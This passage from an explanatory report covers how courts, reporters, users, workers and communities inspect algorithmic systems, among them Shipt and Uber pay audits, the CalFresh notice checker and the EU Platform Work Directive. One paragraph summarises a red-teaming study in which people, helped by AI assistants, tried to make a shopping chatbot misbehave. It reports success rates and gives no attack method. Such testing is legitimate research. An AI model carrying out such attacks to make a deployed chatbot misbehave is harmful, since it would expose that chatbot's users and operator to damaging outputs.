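These cases are not a random sample. Lighthouse centred its series on Rotterdam because the city shared its code, not because its methods were unusual. The dozens of cities that kept their code private may have had better or much worse models. Rotterdam probably also found it easier to hand over a model it had stopped using.

Reporters also have more reason to publish when they find a fault. Suppose reporters examine 100 fraud models, 20 of which are seriously biased, and publish a story about 80% of the biased models and 10% of the others. They would publish 16 stories about biased models and 8 about the rest. Two thirds of the models in the news would be biased, compared with one fifth of all models.

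Court cases are selected in a similar way. The SyRI claimants were a coalition of organisations, and the drivers had a union. People without such support seldom get as far as a judgment, so their cases don't appear in the reports. There is also no comparison group of similar systems that stayed closed. A city may drop a model because it is expensive or doesn't work, and if reporters were asking about it at the time, their story can easily get the credit. The cases can therefore show that disclosure sometimes exposes serious faults, but not how often it does, or how often anyone is better off afterwards.

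### Could a court look inside the model?

In these cases, judges and reporters depended on what an organisation chose to write down or hand over. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) suggests that interpretability might eventually let courts examine the actual grounds for an AI system's decision.

The argument starts from a weakness in how courts review human officials. When an official refuses a disability claim, a court reads her written reasons. But psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgement, so the written reasons may not be the real ones, and nobody can examine her brain to check. An AI system's activations can be inspected, and in principle they might show that a stated reason was a pretext, or that the system really had considered an argument somebody put to it. Experts would analyse the activations, and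 judges would check that the analysis was suitable and properly done, as they already do with other scientific evidence.

Caputo calls this possibility speculative and doesn't test it. It looks distant, because the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested in the laboratory almost never connected a model's behaviour with its cause. A judge would need far more reliable evidence to overturn a refusal. There is also a legal objection that a court may not need to know what caused a decision if the reasons on record are enough to justify it.

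Caputo's more practical proposals don't depend on interpretability. Government agencies would keep a file on each AI system with its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changed a rule would have to follow the procedure for rule changes. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had audited its systems to a set standard. Companies could show their secrets in confidence to the court and the other side's experts, much as the Court of Justice requires in Europe. If the Dutch government had shown the judges a file like this, they could at least have checked whether SyRI was as simple as the government claimed.

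### Checking a refusal against the law

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, check the reasons given for a decision without examining the model behind it. Their case is CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, which must send people a notice stating the legal basis for a refusal. A language model translates the programme's rules and the reasons in the notice into formal logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the rules, reasons, facts and outcome can all be true together.

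In their worked example, a county had stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The rule, in logical form, is

income > limit for household size → not eligible

and the solver found no contradiction. The researchers then changed the outcome to "eligible" and left everything else alone. This time the solver reported a contradiction and identified the rule involved.

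They repeated this with 50 cases from California's public register of appeals, which gave 50 consistent notices and 50 contradictory ones. The solver classified about 98% of the notices correctly but was less good at identifying the rules involved. Its scores for identifying rules ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrongly included rules.

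This was an easy test because the researchers had made every contradictory notice by reversing the outcome. Real offices rarely tell people that they qualify because they earn too much. They are more likely to give a wrong figure or leave out an exception.

The example also has a gap in its logic, because the rule makes people above the limit ineligible but doesn't make people below it eligible. If the county had mistakenly refused a woman with an income of $1,900, her refusal wouldn't contradict the rule. The solver would catch the mistake only if somebody had also entered, as a fact, the county's claim that her income was over the limit. The researchers didn't test mistakes of this kind, and no agency has used the program in its work. The register of appeals also records who won, so a harder test would be whether the program can pick out the notices that claimants successfully challenged.

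## Trials in which affected people do the inspecting

Judges, reporters and researchers did most of the inspecting described so far. People who use an AI system or work under one can also inspect it, and they know things about their own lives that specialists don't. In several trials they found undisclosed faults or pay cuts. They usually needed help from researchers or an organisation, and they rarely had the power to get anything fixed.

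### Users who notice something wrong

In 2020 a white academic posted a photograph of himself and a Black colleague to Twitter. Twitter's software, which cropped large pictures to fit the screen, cut the colleague out. Other users then posted their own test pictures, compared results and argued about the cause. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues collected 15 cases like this. They argue that users find such faults by using a system in situations its testers didn't think of. One company's team had spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software, and learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Some of the users in the 15 cases were experts. Buolamwini began the work that became *Gender Shades* after face-analysis software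 failed to detect her own face.

We can't tell from these cases how often users' suspicions are right, because Shen and colleagues found them by searching news and social media, where a false alarm may leave little trace. Another of the cases also concerned Twitter's cropping. The software had cut the heads off two women in a picture that also showed two men, so users suspected that it favoured men. Twitter's own analysis, published in 2021, reported a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people but, contrary to the users' suspicion, an 8% difference in favour of women over men. The users had seen a real fault in one picture, but a few striking pictures don't reliably show what a system does on average.

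### Tools that organise users

Researchers have since built tools to make this kind of inspection more systematic. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to look for harmful stereotypes in pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The students could compare the results of two prompts side by side, read worked examples from experts and see which topics other students had already covered. They wrote 164 reports, and 84 people recruited online helped check them.

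Comparing pictures helped the students most. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three quarters of the reports compared prompts this way.

The students mostly found the kinds of problem that people already look for. Of the 205 tags they used to name an affected group, 69% concerned race or gender, and no report combined income with age, or education with disability. Students who read more of the worked examples reported problems at a higher rate, but some of their reports were close variations on the examples. Deng and colleagues chose students because they didn't want to burden marginalised communities with an untried tool, so the study doesn't show what those communities would have found. In interviews, ten people who evaluate AI systems for companies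 thought the reports were useful, but this doesn't show whether a company would act on them.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 people to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, both on their own and with AI assistants that suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. With the assistants, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks.

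However, they often accepted the AI's verdict on whether an answer was harmful and submitted its draft report with few changes. This largely defeats the purpose of asking users. Whether an answer does harm can depend on who asked and what they will do with it, and users are supposed to judge that better than software. Automated investigations already cost only a few dollars each, so a company has little need for volunteers to approve what an AI has written.

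Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI. The interviewees wanted to know which problems the users had not looked for and to be able to repeat a successful attack after a repair, and a list of faults is not enough for either.

### Workers who pool their pay records

Workers have a stronger reason to inspect a system that sets their pay. A worker can learn little from their own payslips about how a company treats everyone else, so three projects pooled records from many workers. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) examined Shipt, an American grocery delivery company. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined Uber in Britain, and *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) examined Uber in Colorado.

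| Study | Workers | Records | How they collected the records | Who organised the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calacci and Pentland | 140 | 5,271 orders | Workers sent screenshots by text message | Worker-organisers and Coworker.org, a nonprofit |
| Binns and colleagues | 258 | Over 1.5 million trips | Legal requests for drivers' personal data | Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit |
| Calacci and colleagues | 45 | 76,625 trips | Drivers connected their Uber accounts to a web application | A Colorado union |

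Shipt used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a worker who delivered $50 of groceries earned $8.75 before tips. In 2020 it moved to an unpublished formula and said the new pay would be fairer. *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, on Coworker.org's website, describes how workers began saving screenshots of their pay and compiling them in spreadsheets. Calacci then built a text-message service that read the screenshots automatically and sent each worker a summary of their own pay.

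Because the old pay formula was public, Calacci and Pentland could calculate what each order under the new formula would have paid under the old one. Average pay had risen by 57 cents an order, but 41% of the workers were earning less than before, and half of those had lost at least 10%.

The comparison is convincing for these 140 people but is weaker evidence about Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000, because workers who thought they had lost money had more reason to send screenshots. The software also made mistakes, such as reading a $16 payment as $6, which would look like a pay cut. The researchers threw out orders whose figures didn't add up, which should have removed many of these errors. Some Shipt workers went on strike in October 2020, but Calacci and Pentland don't report any change to the company's formula.

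In Britain, the data came from Uber's own systems. Worker Info Exchange, which also took part in the Dutch litigation against Uber and Ola, requested it on the drivers' behalf. A typical response contained more than 40 files that few people could have understood without help. Binns and colleagues worked with the organisation for two years and discussed with 15 drivers what to measure.

Those discussions affected the results. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out, while a British employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting for a job. A driver who earns £60 in a four-hour evening that includes 90 minutes of waiting makes £24 an hour by Uber's definition and £15 by the tribunal's. An auditor who used the company's definition would miss what many drivers were complaining about.

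In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Over the following year, drivers' average hourly pay was lower, even by Uber's definition, and they waited longer for jobs. Uber's median share of the fare rose, and the company took as much as 50% on some trips. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the new pricing caused all of this, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides may have changed too. Uber has told the press that its share remained stable for many years.

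The Colorado project found that drivers had overestimated Uber's share of their fares. They guessed 55%, but it was 33%, which was still more than the 21% they considered fair. Any group that investigates its own complaint should be prepared to find that it was partly mistaken. Calacci and colleagues report that when the figures didn't support the union's case, its organisers looked for other data that did.

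### From pay records to a law

The same union had failed to get a transparency law passed in 2023. Some organisers thought they had lost because the companies' lobbyists could cite internal data and the union couldn't. In June 2024 Colorado's governor signed a new bill. Since February 2025, companies have had to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received, on one screen after each trip. They must also send data to the state twice a year, according to Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success*.

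Two organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the pay data had helped them negotiate and had influenced the bill's wording. This is weak evidence, because both organisers were partners in the project and the researchers couldn't trace any particular phrase in the law to the data. Single trips on which Uber had kept 80% or more of the fare were especially useful to the organisers, although such trips are a poor guide to ordinary pay.

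A follow-up bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1273* (2026), concerned the share of each fare that companies keep. A state senate committee rejected it by six votes to three in May 2026, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026). Drivers in Colorado can now see how a fare was divided but have no new power over the division. OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* suggests that they could use the figures to win passengers' support, which might help them bargain for a larger share.

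People still disagree about how much of each fare Uber and Lyft keep. Uber says it kept an average of 21% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, while NELP's *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates* puts the figure at around 40% for both companies. NELP, which campaigns for workers, points out that only the companies have pay data for all their drivers. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The rejected bill, for example, would have included money kept to pay taxes and fees in a company's share.

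### New rights for workers' representatives in Europe

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, should give workers' representatives some of this information without a campaign. It requires companies that organise work through apps or websites to tell representatives which automated systems monitor workers or make decisions about them, and which factors those systems use. At least every two years, the companies must also evaluate the systems' effects with the representatives' involvement.

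Two other provisions deal with problems that came up in the trials. Representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a company with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The company must also provide a private channel where workers can contact each other and their representatives, and it may not monitor what they write there.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so where a government has missed the deadline, their representatives may have to wait for a national law before they can use the new rights. It is too early to know whether companies will hand over anything as revealing as the files Worker Info Exchange obtained. Since 2021, Spain has required employers to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms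 that affect working conditions.

### Communities that own or review a model

A community that builds its own model doesn't have to ask anyone for access. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe the Māori language. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours of speech in ten days, which the broadcaster used to train a speech recognition model. Te Hiku Media holds the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and has refused to sell the data to technology companies.

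The model is a neural network, so its weights are as hard to understand as those of any other. But the broadcaster knows what went into the training data, can ask fluent speakers to check the results, and can retrain the model or withdraw it. Few communities have the broadcaster's technical staff or archive of recordings. Building their own model also wouldn't help benefits claimants much, because the office would still use its own fraud score.

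Reviewing somebody else's model takes less work but gives people less control. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed an impact assessment for teams that wanted to use medical images from the National Health Service to develop AI. A team would write down the harms its project might cause, discuss them with a panel of patients and other members of the public, and revise the assessment. A committee would read it before deciding whether to release the images. The panel would have some influence, because the team would still need the committee's approval after meeting it, but it would have no vote. The design alone can't show whether panels would notice harms that experts had missed.

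When a panel's opinion isn't binding, a city can go ahead despite its objections, as Amsterdam did when it piloted Smart Check against the advice of its council of welfare recipients. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* cites a city council meeting in Texas, held late at night in a nearly empty room. A woman asked whether there would be a chance to weigh in, and when the mayor replied that she was doing so now, she asked whether it was "with any power".

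### What it takes to contest a decision

AI companies increasingly consult the public, but they usually choose the participants, the questions and what to do with the answers. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that people also need to be able to challenge decisions from outside, and propose three conditions for this.

- **Capability to organise.** People need ways to find each other, share costs and make demands as a group. Most appeal procedures accept only individual complaints.
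- **Separation of powers.** Several bodies should be able to check a company and each other. A safety auditor whom the company can dismiss at will isn't much of a check.
- **Independent information.** The company shouldn't be the only source of facts about its own system. Audits, public reports of incidents and rights to request records can all supply others.

The Uber drivers in Britain largely met the first and third conditions. They had an organisation and a large set of data, but they still needed a court, a regulator or a strike to make Uber change anything.

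Australia's "robodebt" scheme wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money. It often estimated people's income for each fortnight by averaging their income over a longer period. A student who earned $13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear, averaged over the year, to have earned $500 a fortnight while she was claiming, and could receive a demand for money she didn't owe. Cohen and Suzor attribute the scheme's exposure to a combination of complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class action lawsuits and several official inquiries. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Cohen and Suzor draw their conditions from democratic theory and offer them as a starting point, so the conditions still need testing.

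Arms control offers a rough test of whether such conditions tend to develop by themselves. A small team coded 128 agreements for the power to inspect, the burden of complying and the power to challenge a finding. Inspection powers and burdens rose almost together, while the power to challenge lagged behind. Agreements among many countries tended to give members weaker powers to inspect than two-party agreements did, but more room for consultation.

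The comparison works best for people whom a system monitors. The benefits office inspects its claimants, who must supply documents and attend appointments, and it can easily add a data source without adding a way to appeal. Ride-hail drivers are in a similar position. The finding about larger agreements also resembles the experience of Amsterdam's council, which was included but had little power.

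The comparison fits audits of AI companies badly, because the company is the one being inspected and may have plenty of power to contest the audit, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed. Unlike states, which can refuse to sign a treaty, claimants can't realistically refuse to deal with the benefits office. Counting the clauses in a treaty also doesn't show whether anyone uses them. The study is a reason to check that appeal rights keep up with monitoring, but it isn't a basis for predicting what will happen with AI.

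### Who does the work

One objection to all of these projects is that they ask people, often those the system has already harmed, to work for nothing. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that taking part takes time and money, and that marginalised groups already carry more of the burden. They suggest that companies that want more participation should cover its direct costs. Better tools can also reduce the work. Before the text-message service existed, Shipt organisers spent many hours copying figures from screenshots by hand. The Colorado drivers only had to connect their accounts once, but this meant trusting another company with their login, and some were wary.

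Lack of expertise is harder to overcome. When Calacci and Pentland published their study, no workers' group had used their tool without a researcher's help. Academic researchers also tend to move on when a grant ends, while a company can change its pay formula at any time.

The people who take part may not be typical. The 45 drivers in Colorado were volunteers recruited by a union. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't remove this bias if the same kinds of people keep volunteering. Shipt's workers partly avoided the problem by comparing each order with what the old formula would have paid. The comparison proved that some workers had lost money, which was enough to contradict a claim that everyone was better off. It couldn't show how many had lost money across the company.

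Finally, organisations can ignore what people find. The best reply to this and several of the other objections is to give affected people a permanent organisation with paid technical staff. Such an organisation can keep its data and skills from one dispute to the next, and can take a finding to a court, an employer or the press. Worker Info Exchange already does much of this. A drivers' union in Seattle also published *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), which used drivers' tax data on more than 1.4 million trips to show that the amount Uber takes from each fare had risen steeply since 2019.

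Legal aid offices may be the best intermediaries for benefits claimants, who have no union and often don't know each other. In Arkansas, legal aid lawyers represented disabled people whose hours of home care had fallen after the state began using an algorithm to allocate them. The litigation revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes, which none of the clients could have discovered from their own letters. In 2018 a state court ordered Arkansas to stop using the system because the state hadn't followed the proper procedure for adopting it. The lawyers succeeded because they had a legal rule to enforce as well as evidence of a fault.

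Newsrooms can do similar work, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam, but they choose cases that make good stories. A union wants figures that help it bargain, and a legal aid lawyer's duty is to the client rather than to everyone the system scores. All three can make their findings more trustworthy by publishing their methods and, where privacy allows, their data, so that outsiders can find mistakes, as one did in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.
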